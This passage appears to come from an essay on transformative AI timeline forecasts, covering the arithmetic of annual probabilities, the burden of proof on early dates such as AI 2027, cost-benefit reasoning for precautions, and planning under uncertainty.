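A confident forecast that transformative AI is decades away is also a strong claim. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* shows that if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI each year, the chance of disaster within a century is 63%. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of when AI will arrive. To be 90% sure that transformative AI won't arrive in the next 20 years, a forecaster has to put the average chance in any one year at about 0.5%. That estimate may be right, but being unsure what will happen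 doesn't justify a number so low.

Predicting a specific early date requires more support than doubting it. Lifland's AI 2027 team has to explain why 2027 is more likely than all the later years combined, while a sceptic who says "probably not 2027" has much less to prove. The sceptic has more to prove with each additional year they rule out. Someone who rules out everything before 2045 is making about as specific a claim as Lifland's team.

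### Belief and precaution

How likely an event is and whether to prepare for it are separate questions. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above C/L.

Suppose early transformative AI would do $100 billion of avoidable damage, and $1 billion of monitoring and emergency planning would prevent it. The plan is worthwhile if the probability of early arrival is above 1%, so someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both support the plan. If the plan cost $30 billion instead, only the second person should support it. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore support cheap preparations without changing their forecast, and the dispute over dates matters most for expensive measures.

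titotal's strongest complaint about AI 2027 is that people were basing life decisions on it. Someone who learns to use AI tools loses little if transformative AI turns out to be decades away, but someone who leaves university because a career seems pointless could lose a great deal. He recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. That advice is sound even for readers unconvinced by his criticism of the model, because following it doesn't require knowing when transformative AI will arrive.
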